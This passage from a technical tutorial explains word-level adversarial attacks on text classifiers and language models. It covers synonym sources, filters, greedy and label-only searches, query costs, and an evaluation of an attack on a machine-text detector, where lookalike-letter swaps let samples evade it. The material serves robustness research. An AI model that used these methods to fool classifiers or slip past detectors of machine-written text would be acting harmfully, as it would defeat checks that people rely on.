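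1. **Tag the word.** A program that labels parts of speech marks "boards" as a plural noun, which rules out the verb (to board a ship). The lemma is "board".
2. **Collect its synsets.** These are {board, plank}, {board, committee} and {board}.
3. **Gather the lemmas.** The list is now board, plank, board, committee, board.
4. **Restore the inflection.** In the plural, it becomes boards, planks, boards, committees, boards.
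5. **Remove duplicates and the original word.** This leaves "planks" and "committees". Any duplicate left in the list would waste a call to the target model.

Before the inflection step, the list of substitutes for a lemma $\ell$ with part of speech $p$ is

$$C_0(\ell, p) = \Big(\bigcup_{s \in S(\ell, p)} s\Big) \setminus \{\ell\},$$

where $S(\ell, p)$ contains every synset of that part of speech that includes $\ell$. The union is what lets "committees" in. It covers all senses of the noun, but the sentence uses only one of them, and the tagger can't help because both senses are nouns. Miller and colleagues in fact define synonymy relative to a context: two words are synonyms there if swapping them doesn't change whether the statement is true. The lookup ignores the context.

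The examples in Ren and colleagues' paper include several such errors. In one edited film review, "a true story" becomes "a true level", because a story can also be a floor of a building. In another text, the toy brand "My Little Pony" becomes "My Little Jigger", because a pony and a jigger are both small measures of spirits.

Skipping other steps of the lookup causes different errors. "Commodity" and "bum" in the table are synonyms of the nouns "good" and "behind", but the sentence uses "good" as an adjective and "behind" as a preposition, so the first step should have excluded both substitutes. A program that skips the inflection step may use the base form where the sentence needs a different form. In one review from Ren and colleagues, which says a film was "not based" on a true story, "based" is replaced with "found" instead of "founded". Irregular forms have to be listed individually,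 and some current wordnets store them with the word, as *WordNet Structure* (Bond, 2026) shows with "child" and "children".

WordNet's other weakness is that it offers few substitutes. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) counted an average of 3.1 to 3.6 substitutes per word on three datasets, and found none for "pie".

### HowNet and shared sememes

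Zang and colleagues take their substitutes from HowNet, which describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning called *sememes*. Each sense of a word has its own set of sememes. If $M(s)$ is the set for sense $s$, then $w'$ may replace $w$ when

$$M(s) = M(s') \quad \text{for some sense } s \text{ of } w \text{ and some sense } s' \text{ of } w'.$$

The two words must also share a part of speech, and the program replaces only content words (mostly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). It reduces words to their base forms before comparing them and restores the inflection afterwards.

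This produces far more candidates than WordNet, averaging 11.0 to 13.9 per word on the same datasets. It also covers proper nouns and other words for which WordNet has no synonyms. For "pie" it finds about 60 substitutes, including "cake", "pizza", "cheese", "ham" and "popcorn".

Zang and colleagues reason that words with the same sememes should have the same meaning, but the list for "pie" suggests that such words often only name the same kind of thing. Whether this matters depends on the task. Replacing "pie" with "ham" in a film review is unlikely to change the reviewer's verdict, but in a prompt that asks how long to bake a pie, it changes the correct answer. HowNet doesn't solve the problem of senses either, because two words count as substitutes if they share one sense, even if the sentence uses a different one.

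TAMPERS combines WordNet with HowNet and keeps up to 50 words that have the same part of speech as the original and the closest embeddings to it. Its only change in the table, replacing "good" with "harmless", is grammatical but makes the praise much fainter.

### Adjusted word vectors

Embeddings can supply substitutes without a dictionary. The usual measure of closeness between two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

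$$\cos(e_w, e_{w'}) = \frac{e_w \cdot e_{w'}}{\lVert e_w \rVert \, \lVert e_{w'} \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Ordinary embeddings come from the contexts in which words occur, and antonyms occur in much the same contexts. People write about cheap hotels and expensive hotels in similar sentences, so the vectors for "cheap" and "expensive" end up close together.

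TextFooler therefore uses *counter-fitted* vectors, which are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Jin and colleagues chose them for their results on SimLex-999, a test of how well a model captures similarity of meaning. TextFooler ranks the whole vocabulary by cosine similarity to the original word and takes up to the top $N = 50$ words that score above $\delta = 0.7$. Raising $N$ or lowering $\delta$ gives more varied candidates but makes them less similar in meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) instead gives TextFooler's minimum similarity as 0.5.

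Vectors can supply neighbours for any word in their vocabulary, and the adjustment makes antonyms less likely. However, each spelling has only one vector for all its senses. In one TextFooler example, "a surprisingly romantic ride" becomes "a surprisingly sappy motorbike". In another, "great character interaction" becomes "gargantuan character interaction". Zang and colleagues looked for substitutes for "pie" using an attack that combines word vectors and a language model, and the list included "shoemaker", perhaps because a cobbler is both a dessert and a person who mends shoes.

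Inflected forms have their own vectors too, so they appear as neighbours, and no separate step makes them fit the grammar. This can turn "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick". Morris and colleagues ran a grammar checker on 3,115 texts edited by TextFooler and by a genetic attack that also uses counter-fitted vectors. The checker found "a" or "an" before a plural 294 times, compared with 20 times in the original texts.

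### Language models as a source

A *masked language model*, such as BERT, learns to predict hidden words from the rest of a sentence. An attack can hide a word and take the model's most probable predictions as candidate replacements. Unlike WordNet or a table of vectors, the model uses the whole sentence, so its candidates are usually more fluent.

But a word can fit a sentence well and still mean the opposite of the original. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a reviewer calls an actress "the only reason to watch this silly film", and an attack named BAE replaces "silly" with "wonderful". Both adjectives suit a film review, and hiding "silly" removes much of the evidence of what the reviewer thought. A classifier that now rates the review as positive has hardly made an error, yet the attack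 counts as a success. In the same set of examples, "willing to put up with a lot" becomes "hard to put up with a lot". Substitution can also break the grammar, as in BERT-Attack's version of the sentence about the good film, which contains "in after of".

Wang and colleagues instead ask a large language model for synonyms. Their method, LLM-Attack, gives the model the sentence and the word to replace, and requests 15 synonyms that preserve the sentence's meaning and grammar, ranked by how similar the edited sentence would be to the original. They used ChatGLM-Pro, set to vary its answers as little as possible. Such a model can use the sentence to identify which sense of "board" is meant, and an antonym would go against the request to preserve the meaning.

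A language model asked for synonyms may return something other than a list of words, which is partly why Wang and colleagues use a similarity filter. Asking for a fixed number of synonyms is also risky, since few English words have 15 good synonyms in a given sentence and the later suggestions are likely to fit less well. Models may also break up set phrases, as happened to Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" in the test by Kostić and colleagues. Unlike a dictionary, a hosted model can change between runs of the same attack, which makes the candidate set harder to reproduce.

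### Replacing names and numbers

PWWS also replaces *named entities*, which here include people, places, organisations and numbers. For each one, Ren and colleagues allow a single substitute of the same type. Their rule, written as a formula, is

$$e_{\text{adv}} = \underset{e \,\in\, D \setminus D_y,\ \text{type}(e) = \text{type}(w)}{\arg\max} \ \text{freq}(e),$$

where $D$ is the dictionary, $D_y$ holds the entities that occur in texts of the correct class $y$, and $\text{freq}(e)$ counts how often $e$ occurs. Read literally, this requires an entity that never appears in texts of class $y$. In the negative film reviews they print, however, the replacement is "7", which surely appears in other negative reviews too. Their own description of these examples is looser: 7 is the most frequent number in positive reviews.

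The edited sentence makes a different factual claim, so the substitute isn't a synonym. "It took me three attempts to get through this movie" becomes seven attempts, and an "18" age certificate becomes a "7". The reviewer dislikes the film in both cases, so the label is still correct. It may not be when "7" replaces the whole rating "1/10", and changing a request for three examples to seven would change the meaning of an instruction. The method also uses the dataset's labels to choose an entity associated with the wrong class, which makes it more like Samanta and Mehta's opposite-class keywords than a thesaurus.

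For some tasks, replacing an entity is legitimate. To test systems that find names in text, *RockNER*, by Lin, Gao and colleagues, replaces each target entity with another of the same class from the database Wikidata. If one person's name replaces another, the correct label is still "person".

The version of PWWS in the TextAttack software leaves out this step because the step needs the full dataset and its labels in advance. Results labeled "PWWS" can therefore come from two different attacks. LLM-Attack doesn't edit named entities at all.

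### The filters

Whatever the source, the list still contains words that don't fit the sentence. TextFooler applies three filters in order before querying the target model, so rejected words don't use up the query budget.

The *stop-word* filter prevents changes to very common words, such as "the", "when" and "none", mainly to keep the grammar intact. It uses fixed lists, to which LLM-Attack adds pronouns because replacing them often produces errors like "Me enjoys sci-fi", another of the BAE examples.

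The *part-of-speech* filter keeps a candidate only if it belongs to the same word class as the original. It would have stopped "commodity" and "bum". If it compares only broad classes, it can't stop "know" from becoming "knew", because both are verbs. It also doesn't check meaning, so it would allow a swap between "level" and "story", which are both nouns.

The *sentence-similarity* filter compares the text before and after the candidate is substituted. A *sentence encoder*, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector, encodes both versions, and the filter keeps the candidate if the cosine between the vectors exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. TextFooler uses Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found this encoder insensitive to antonyms and mismatched synonyms, which is a serious weakness in a filter meant to protect meaning. The two versions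 share nearly all their words, so their vectors are close whatever the new word means.

It also matters which text serves as the reference. Jin and colleagues describe a comparison with the original, but their printed algorithm compares each candidate text with the text as edited so far. Small shifts can then add up. If two successive edits each have a similarity of $\epsilon$ to the version before, the similarity between the final text and the original can be as low as

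$$2\epsilon^2 - 1,$$

which is 0.62 for $\epsilon = 0.9$. This is the worst case, with both edits pushing the vector in the same direction, but a search that looks for damage has no reason to avoid it.

The last rule allows only *one change per word*. Without it, a search could replace a word, then replace the replacement, and drift from the original meaning. The same formula applies to word vectors, so at the threshold of 0.7, a neighbour of a neighbour can have a cosine of −0.02 with the original word and may be unrelated to it. A ranked greedy search satisfies the rule automatically, but a full greedy search can return to the same word in a later round.

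TextAttack's PWWS has only the stop-word filter and the rule of one change per word. It doesn't check part of speech or sentence similarity.

### How thresholds change the candidate set

Suppose the word to replace is "silly" in "this silly film" and a source has proposed six substitutes. The similarities below are invented for illustration.

| Candidate | Part of speech | Word similarity | Sentence similarity |
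|---|---|---|---|
| foolish | adjective | 0.93 | 0.985 |
| ridiculous | adjective | 0.78 | 0.970 |
| goofy | adjective | 0.72 | 0.960 |
| childish | adjective | 0.58 | 0.950 |
| nonsense | noun | 0.74 | 0.930 |
| wonderful | adjective | 0.12 | 0.960 |

The part-of-speech filter removes "nonsense". A sentence threshold of 0.9 removes nothing more, so without a word threshold, "wonderful" remains. A word threshold of 0.5 removes "wonderful" and leaves four candidates, and raising it to 0.7 leaves three. With a word threshold of 0.9 and a sentence threshold of 0.98, only "foolish" remains.

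The choices for each word multiply across a text. Ten words with three candidates each give $4^{10} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ edited versions, compared with 1,023 if each word has only one candidate.

Morris and colleagues measured the effect on TextFooler. They used human ratings to choose thresholds of 0.9 for word similarity and 0.98 for sentence similarity, and added a grammar checker. They attacked BERT classifiers with these strict filters, then removed one filter at a time. The table gives the attack success rates.

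| Filters | Yelp reviews | IMDB reviews | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 93.2% | 85.0% | 86.6% |
| All strict filters | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% |
| Strict, without the word threshold | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% |
| Strict, without the sentence threshold | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% |
| Strict, without the grammar checker | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% |

The word threshold has by far the largest effect. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeds slightly more often than the original TextFooler did, even though every edit still has to pass the sentence threshold of 0.98. The grammar checker has little effect once both thresholds are in place. Even with strict thresholds, a bad edit can pass all the filters. One changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", which alters what the reviewer is telling people to avoid.

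### Why success rates alone don't compare attacks

Only the filters changed in these experiments, so filters alone could explain a large difference between two published attacks. Jin and colleagues reported higher success rates for TextFooler than an earlier paper had for the genetic attack, which required a word similarity of 0.75. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same substitutes and filters, the genetic search did slightly better but needed many more calls.

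Filters can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. With its original settings, BAE succeeded against BERT on 67.5% of IMDB reviews, compared with 53.7% for LLM-Attack. Wang and colleagues then ran BAE with LLM-Attack's filters, and its success rate fell to 36.4%. The ranking also reversed on their other two datasets.

Even shared filters may favour one source of substitutes. Under the same conditions, TextFooler succeeded on 76.0% of the IMDB reviews, more than LLM-Attack did. One shared filter limits the distance between word vectors, and TextFooler already picks its candidates by that distance, so it loses fewer of them. It can also start with up to 50 candidates per word, whereas LLM-Attack requests 15.

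A higher success rate may not mean more valid adversarial prompts. When Zang and colleagues loosened the thresholds of the genetic attack, its success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successful edits that human judges said kept the correct label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two figures shows that the share of texts with a valid adversarial example fell slightly, from about 49% to 47%. Against an LSTM, the same calculation gives a rise from 44% to 54%, less than half the 23-point rise in the success rate.

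## Accepting an edit only if the loss falls

The filters leave a list of words that the search may use, and the target model's response decides which of them, if any, goes into the text. For the word at position $i$, the search calls the model once per candidate and picks the one with the lowest attack loss,

$$c^* = \underset{c \in C(w_i)}{\arg\min}\ L(x'_{i \to c}),$$

where $x'$ is the text as edited so far. It then applies the acceptance test:

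$$x' \leftarrow \begin{cases} x'_{i \to c^*} & \text{if } L(x'_{i \to c^*}) < L(x'), \\ x' & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The second step, comparing the loss before and after the edit, is needed because every synonym may leave the prediction unchanged or strengthen it, even for an important word. Without this comparison, the search would still insert the best candidate, using up part of the perturbation budget and moving the text further from the original for no gain. The comparison also ensures that the attack loss never rises.

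### How published searches apply the rule

Jin and colleagues' TextFooler first checks whether any candidate flips the label. If none does, it compares the lowest probability among the candidates with the current one.

The order of these checks can matter when a model has more than two classes. Suppose the current probabilities are 0.42 for the correct class and 0.40 and 0.18 for the others, and a candidate changes them to 0.43, 0.44 and 0.13. The model now gives a wrong answer, although the attack loss has risen by 0.01. A program that compared losses first would reject this edit and miss the adversarial prompt.

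When several candidates change the model's answer, TextFooler picks the most similar one, which helps preserve the meaning but can leave the model wrong by only a small margin.

TextFooler's printed algorithm includes the comparison with the current loss, but the paper's prose leaves it out. In the prose, the program takes the candidate with the lowest probability and goes on to the next word. An attack rebuilt from the prose alone would accept edits that help the model.

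PWWS has no acceptance test. After making each precomputed replacement, it checks only whether the model's answer has flipped. A synonym that lowered the probability of the correct answer in the original text may not lower it once other words have changed, but PWWS keeps it anyway. The ranking gives some protection, because a word whose synonyms all raise the probability of the correct answer has a negative best drop $\Delta P^*$ and goes to the end of the list.

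A software version of an attack may follow a different rule from the original attack of the same name. TextAttack runs PWWS with the same search class it uses for TextFooler. For PWWS, the ranking function tests every synonym in the original text but returns only the order of the words, so the search has to choose each substitute again in the edited text when it reaches that word. The documentation also describes TextFooler's search as ranking words by masking them, although Jin and colleagues delete them.

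In the pseudocode that Yoo and colleagues published for ranked greedy search, the best candidate for each word replaces the current text whether or not it lowers the loss. Read literally, the pseudocode also ends the whole search at the first word that has no valid candidates. A few missing lines can change both the success rate and the number of edits, so anyone comparing two results needs to check the code that produced them.

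### TextFooler's results in 2020

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts from each dataset. The table gives the results for a 110-million-parameter BERT model that they had trained separately for each task. In SNLI and MultiNLI, the model takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

| Data | Average words per text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Average calls |
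|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Short film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG's News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI (matched set) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for Yelp, a fall from 95.6% to 6.8%. By the table's figures, the search succeeded on 93.2% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly.

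The search changed 13.9% of the words in a typical 152-word Yelp review, or about 21 words, which is a lot for an attack meant to go unnoticed. Ranking took about 153 of the 827 calls, and the remaining 674 tested substitutes. That is about 32 tests for each word changed, including those for words where the search rejected every candidate.

Older models were easier to fool. A CNN classified none of the attacked IMDB reviews correctly after the search changed 3.5% of the words, and an LSTM's accuracy fell to 0.3% with 5.1% changed. For all three models, accuracy after the attack was highest on fake news detection, apparently because, as Jin and colleagues found, it is easy to make a real news story look fake to the classifier but much harder to make a fake one look real.

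Without the sentence-similarity filter, the attack cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 11.2% instead of 13.6%, and changed 4.0% of the words instead of 6.1%. The average number of calls fell from 1,134 to 884, even though removing the filter leaves more candidates to test for each word. With more damaging words available, the search evidently made BERT misclassify the text sooner.

These numbers are for small classifiers from before 2020, tested with TextFooler's own fairly loose filters. When Morris and colleagues later applied strict filters, the success rate on Yelp was 5.3%. The table is good evidence that the search finds damaging edits when the candidate set contains them, but weaker evidence about how many of the resulting texts a reader would accept.

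### A worked example

Suppose a two-class sentiment model correctly classifies "The film was a gripping and honest story" as positive, with a probability of 0.92. Ranking the words by deletion puts "gripping" first, followed by "honest", "story" and "film". The search then runs as follows, with invented numbers.

| Word | Candidate | Current loss | Loss with candidate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
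| gripping | engrossing | 0.92 | 0.84 | keep |
| honest | truthful | 0.84 | 0.71 | keep |
| story | tale | 0.71 | 0.74 | reject |
| story | narrative | 0.71 | 0.73 | reject |
| film | picture | 0.71 | 0.48 | keep; the label flips |

The result is "The picture was an engrossing and truthful story", after 14 calls: one for the original, eight to rank the words and five to test candidates. The change from "a" to "an" has to be made by hand, because TextFooler doesn't change words like "a" and would leave "a engrossing".

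Replacing "film" with "picture" gave the largest fall, 0.23, even though the deletion ranking placed "film" last. Removing the word hardly affects the model, and the ranking didn't take replacements into account. With a perturbation budget of two words, the search would have stopped at 0.71 and reported a failure.

"Picture" might not have flipped the label on its own. Probabilities near 1 move little even when the model's confidence weakens considerably, so early edits look less effective than later ones. The odds, $F_y/(1-F_y)$, give a fairer comparison. "Engrossing" cuts the odds of a correct answer from 11.5 to 5.25, "truthful" cuts them to 2.45 and "picture" to 0.92, so each edit lowers the odds by between 53% and 63%. If "picture" had the same proportional effect on the unedited sentence, it would lower the probability only from 0.92 to 0.81. On this assumption, all three edits are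 necessary, and "picture" flips the label partly because the earlier edits had already lowered the odds.

Under the same assumption, a search without the acceptance test would have put "narrative" into the text at the third step, raising the loss to 0.73. "Picture" would then have lowered it to 0.505, not quite enough for a wrong answer, with no words left to try. PWWS would probably have avoided this failure. Under the same assumption, neither synonym for "story" lowers the loss in the original sentence, so PWWS would have made the other three replacements first.

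A ranked greedy search never retries a rejected word, even if it would help later. Suppose "picture" had lowered the loss only to 0.52. The list of words would be finished and the search would return nothing. Yet "tale" might now lower the loss to 0.47, because it was tested when the sentence was about a film, and the sentence is now about a picture. A full greedy search would discover this because it tests every word again in the next round.

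The search also doesn't revisit edits it has kept. It chose "engrossing" when the loss was 0.92, and that change might no longer be necessary by the end. Restoring each changed word in turn and checking whether the answer stays wrong would take three more calls in this example. TextFooler skips this check and returns the text as soon as the label flips.

### When the loss is a noisy estimate

The comparison in TextFooler is exact because a classifier normally returns the same probabilities for the same text. But when an attack edits an instruction and estimates the loss from a sample of items, or when a language model generates its answers with some randomness, the search compares two estimates and may accept an edit that lowered the estimated loss only by chance.

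Suppose an instruction gives a true accuracy of 0.80, and the tester measures each edited version on 25 fresh items. The standard error, which describes how far such a measurement typically lies from the true value, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{25}} = 0.08.$$

Now suppose that ten candidates for a word all have no effect. Their measured accuracies will scatter around 0.80, and the search takes the lowest. For ten independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest lies on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean, so the best of the ten useless edits appears to lower accuracy by

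$$1.54 \times 0.08 \approx 0.12.$$

The apparent effect grows with the number of edits tested. TextFooler considers up to 50 candidates for each word. If all 50 were useless, the best would still appear to lower accuracy by nearly 0.2. The first round of a full greedy search on a 40-word prompt tests 400 edits. If all 400 were useless, the best would appear to lower accuracy by roughly 0.25.

The acceptance test barely protects against this. A useless edit has a 38% chance of scoring below 0.80 on 25 items, so at least one of ten will do so in about 99% of cases. The search keeps that edit and records a loss of perhaps 0.68, and all later edits must then beat this figure, which was reached by chance. If an edit to the next word really lowers accuracy to 0.75, it has only about a 15% chance of measuring below 0.68, so the search will usually reject it. Noise therefore leads the search to accept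 useless edits at the first few words and reject useful ones afterwards.

Using more items reduces the error slowly, because the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size. Reducing the apparent effect of the best of ten useless edits from 0.12 to 0.03 takes 16 times as many items, or 400 per candidate. Testing ten candidates for a single word would then require 4,000 calls.

A paired comparison uses the calls better. The tester runs the original and the edited instruction on the same items and looks only at those where the result changes. If $b$ items go from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the estimated fall in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$. For an edit with no real effect, its standard error is about

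$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

If two of the 25 answers change, the standard error of the difference is 0.057. Measuring the two versions on separate sets of 25 items would roughly double it, to 0.113. Pairing removes the noise that comes from one set having harder items than the other.

Luck still affects the result, because the search picks the candidate that happened to do worst on these particular items. To correct for this, the tester can retest the finished prompt and the original on held-out items that the search did not use. If the edits were useless, the measured accuracy will return to about 0.80. With 200 held-out items the standard error is 0.028, so a real fall of 0.12 would stand out clearly. The result needs to come from a single retest, because trying several finished prompts on the held-out items and reporting the worst would bring back the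 selection problem.

The acceptance test could also require a minimum fall in the loss. To keep the chance of accepting any of ten useless edits near 5%, the fall would have to exceed about 2.6 standard errors, or 0.21 with 25 items and a known starting accuracy. Hardly any single synonym has so large an effect, so the search would also reject most of the useful edits. A small margin combined with a held-out retest seems more practical.

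If the model's answers vary between runs, even a single text needs repeated calls. One wrong answer after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused it if the model also gets the original wrong in one run out of five. Repeated runs of the unedited prompt can serve as the baseline, and Gohari Sadr and colleagues used them this way.

### Searching with labels only

When an instruction is tested on many items, the share of wrong answers gives a graded loss even if the model returns no probabilities. Label-only access is a problem when the attack targets a single text, because the loss stays at 1 until the answer flips. In the worked example, replacing "gripping" with "engrossing" would leave the loss at 1, so the search would restore "gripping". It would reject "truthful" for the same reason. It would then test "picture" in an otherwise unedited sentence, where the probability might fall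 to 0.81 but the label would stay the same. The search would therefore reject each of the three edits, although together they flip the answer.

*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by starting from a text that the model already gets wrong. Replacing a few words in such a text easily makes the answer correct again, so the attacker can tell from the labels which edits matter.

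The first stage gives random synonyms to the words of the text until the label flips. The result may have far more changes than necessary, and the second stage tries to reduce them. Its aim is

$$\min_{x'} \ \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{W} \mathbb{1}(w'_i \neq w_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq y,$$

where $f(x')$ is the model's answer and the sum counts the changed words. The number of changes has taken the place of the attack loss as the graded quantity. In each step, the program picks up to five changed words and either restores the original or tries another synonym. It keeps the new text if the model still errs and goes back to the previous one if not.

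Suppose the random stage turns the example into "The picture was an absorbing and truthful narrative", and the model classifies it as negative. Changing "narrative" back to "story" leaves the answer wrong, so the refinement keeps "story". Changing "picture" back to "film" makes the answer correct again, so the refinement undoes that change and keeps "picture".

TextHacker also learns from these trials. It keeps a weight for every candidate at every position, starting from zero. After a successful step, the new word gains 0.5 and the old one loses 1; after a failed step, the new word loses 0.5 and the old one gains 1. The weights at the position of "story" now add up to −0.5, and those at the position of "film" to 0.5. The program chooses the next positions to alter with probability

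$$p_i = \frac{1-\sigma(\mathcal{W}_i)}{\sum_k \big[1-\sigma(\mathcal{W}_k)\big]}, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $\mathcal{W}_i$ is the total weight at position $i$. The numerator for "picture" has dropped from 0.5 to 0.38, so the program is less likely to disturb it again. It works on four adversarial texts at once and also mixes pairs of them, which can get it out of a dead end that single replacements can't.

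With a limit of 2,000 calls per text, TextHacker made BERT misclassify 63.2% of Yelp reviews while changing 6.7% of the words, and 81.5% of IMDB reviews while changing 3.4%. Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than a quarter of the words. Two earlier label-only attacks succeeded on 57.1% and 58.3% of the Yelp reviews.

More surprisingly, a genetic algorithm and a particle swarm attack reached only 36.6% and 47.9% on the same reviews, even though both had access to scores. Both attacks maintain many versions of a text at once, so they need many calls. The comparison didn't include a ranked greedy search, so it isn't evidence that labels are as useful as scores. TextFooler's 93.2% on Yelp isn't directly comparable, because TextFooler considers up to 50 neighbours of a word and TextHacker considers only four.

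Starting from a heavily changed text takes many calls, and Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, work outwards from the original instead. They look for a *pivot set*, a small group of words that keeps the answer in place however the rest of the text changes. For a set $S$, they define the retention precision as

$$p_S = \Pr\big[f(z) = f(x)\big],$$

where $z$ is a copy of the text with all the words in $S$ intact and others randomly masked. The program starts with an empty set and adds the word that raises $p_S$ most, until $p_S$ exceeds a threshold. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the first word is "great". The estimate is still too low, so the program adds "character", and the pair passes. The attack then replaces these words with near neighbours, preferring the ones that keep the sentence most similar to the original.

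Each estimate of $p_S$ comes from a limited number of yes-or-no answers, so choosing the highest one runs into the same selection problem as before. PivotAttack deals with it by computing confidence bounds. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $N$ masked copies kept the label, the bounds are the lowest and highest values of $q$ that satisfy

$$\hat{p}\log\frac{\hat{p}}{q} + (1-\hat{p})\log\frac{1-\hat{p}}{1-q} < \frac{\beta}{N}.$$

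With $\beta = 3$, which corresponds to an error rate of 5%, the lower bound is 0.57 for a label that survived in 20 of 25 copies and 0.69 for one that survived in 80 of 100. When the program compares several sets, it uses a larger $\beta$ that grows with the number of sets and rounds, because one of many estimates may be high by chance. It also draws more copies for the leading set and its closest competitor than for the others, until their bounds separate. Testing edited instructions the same way could take fewer calls, since clearly useless candidates would need few items.

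The bounds apply only to the choice of words and don't show that replacing those words will flip the label. If "gripping" and "honest" are each enough to keep a review positive, "gripping" may qualify as a pivot set on its own, but the label will stay positive when the search replaces it. PivotAttack partly addresses this by trying the next most promising words if calls remain. It also skips texts whose label almost never changes under random masking. This reduces the number of calls, but a synonym can cause errors that a mask does not. Liang and colleagues report that, with a limit of 100 calls per text, the method outperformed seven earlier label-only attacks, including TextHacker.

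Both methods assume that the answer comes from a fixed list, but a language model told to choose between "Joy", "Love", "Sadness" and a few other emotions may reply "Happy". *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) collects a model's answers to 50 texts, groups the texts and answers into a few broad clusters, and trains a substitute model to predict the cluster. The tester has full access to the substitute and can again compute a graded loss, and the target needs only one call per attacked text. The highest success rate was 50.81%. For language models, however, the stated goal is only to change the answer, so a move from "Joy" to "Happy" would count as a success, though few readers would call it an error.

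### When no edit passes the test

A search can also end without accepting any edits. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) ran a greedy word-swap search against a RoBERTa-based detector of machine-written text. The search used BERT to generate substitutes and, at each step, kept the one that lowered the detector's score most. For 49 of the 50 samples, no substitution lowered the score enough to be accepted.

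Creanga and Dinu conclude that the detector draws on the whole text, because if it had relied on a few telltale words, a search would have found them. Other results in the paper fit this reading. For example, the detector still caught 95% of machine texts after a language model had rewritten them three times to sound more human.

Another possible reason is that the scores started so close to 1 that a useful edit barely lowered them. The texts in the rewriting experiment had an average score of 0.9999 before any changes, which is odds of about 10,000 to 1. An edit that halves those odds lowers the score only to 0.9998, while the same edit would lower a score of 0.92 to 0.85. It would take 14 such edits to flip the detector's answer, and a search that requires a noticeable fall in the score would reject the first. Creanga and Dinu don't say how large a fall they required. If the 50 samples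 had similar scores, the search may have rejected edits that together would have flipped the detector's answer.

The detector may also have been a poor target for word swaps. It labelled 76.3% of formal human texts as machine-written, so an edited text had to change a lot before the detector classified it as human. In a separate test with 300 generated texts, the only ones to escape detection were very repetitive, reusing the same few verbs. Replacing words one at a time seldom makes a text more repetitive. Character changes worked much better. Swapping 20% of the letters for lookalikes from other alphabets got 41% of samples past the detector.

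The result is therefore good evidence that this search found no single influential word, but only weak evidence that the detector is robust. Running the search again on the logarithm of the odds would help show whether the signal is spread across the text or the scores were too close to 1 to reveal a change. Each swap should still shift the log-odds only slightly if the signal is spread out. If the scores were too close to 1, some swaps should clearly lower the log-odds even though they barely changed the probabilities.

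## Stopping rules, query costs and wider searches

The search against the text detector ended because hardly any edits passed the acceptance test. Searches also end for other reasons, and their stopping rules affect how many queries they use and their reported success rate.

### When a search stops

| Stopping rule | When the search ends | Effect on the attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The target model gives a wrong answer | The text counts as a success, however narrow the margin |
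| No words left | The search has visited every word it may change | The text counts as a failure, even if a second pass would have helped |
| Perturbation budget | The search has changed the largest permitted number or share of words | A tighter budget lowers the rate |
| Similarity floor | No remaining substitute keeps the text similar enough to the original | A higher floor lowers the rate |
| Query budget | The search has made the largest permitted number of calls | A smaller budget lowers the rate, especially on long texts |

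Attacks define success differently. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, while Lei and colleagues continue until the wrong class has a probability of 0.7. Continuing to this threshold requires more edits, but makes the model less likely to return to the correct answer if its output varies a little.

The simplest search in *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) goes through the words in random order, tries one random substitute for each and keeps it if the loss falls. It made BERT misclassify 11.5% of short film reviews. The rate rose to 17.3% when the search could return to words it had already visited. Part of that gain comes from a looser constraint, because the search could then replace the same word more than once.

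Perturbation budgets can have a larger effect. Lei and colleagues ran one search against a CNN with limits of 5% and 20% on the share of words it could change. The higher limit raised the success rate from 20.7% to 55.9% on Yelp reviews and from 12.9% to 45.3% on emails, but only from 39.7% to 45.4% on news articles. Limits differ widely between papers, so the success rates of their attacks aren't directly comparable. The limit was 10% of the words in the LimeAttack tests, just under 25% for TextHacker, and 50% for an earlier attack that Lei and colleagues used for comparison, while TextFooler has no limit.

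A similarity floor often works like a perturbation budget, because each edit tends to move the text a little further from the original until no more edits are allowed.

Query limits mostly hinder attacks on long texts. Liang and colleagues found that TextHacker, limited to 100 queries, fooled one of their target models on 44.9% of short film reviews but only 14.5% of Yelp reviews, which are longer. Ranking the words in a 150-word review by deleting each in turn takes 150 queries, so a search that starts this way would reach the limit before making its first edit.

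### What each search costs

Suppose a text has $W$ words with $T$ substitutes each, and the search makes $k$ edits. If each of the first $k$ words in the ranking gives a successful edit, a ranked greedy search takes

$$Q_{\text{ranked}} = 1 + W + kT$$

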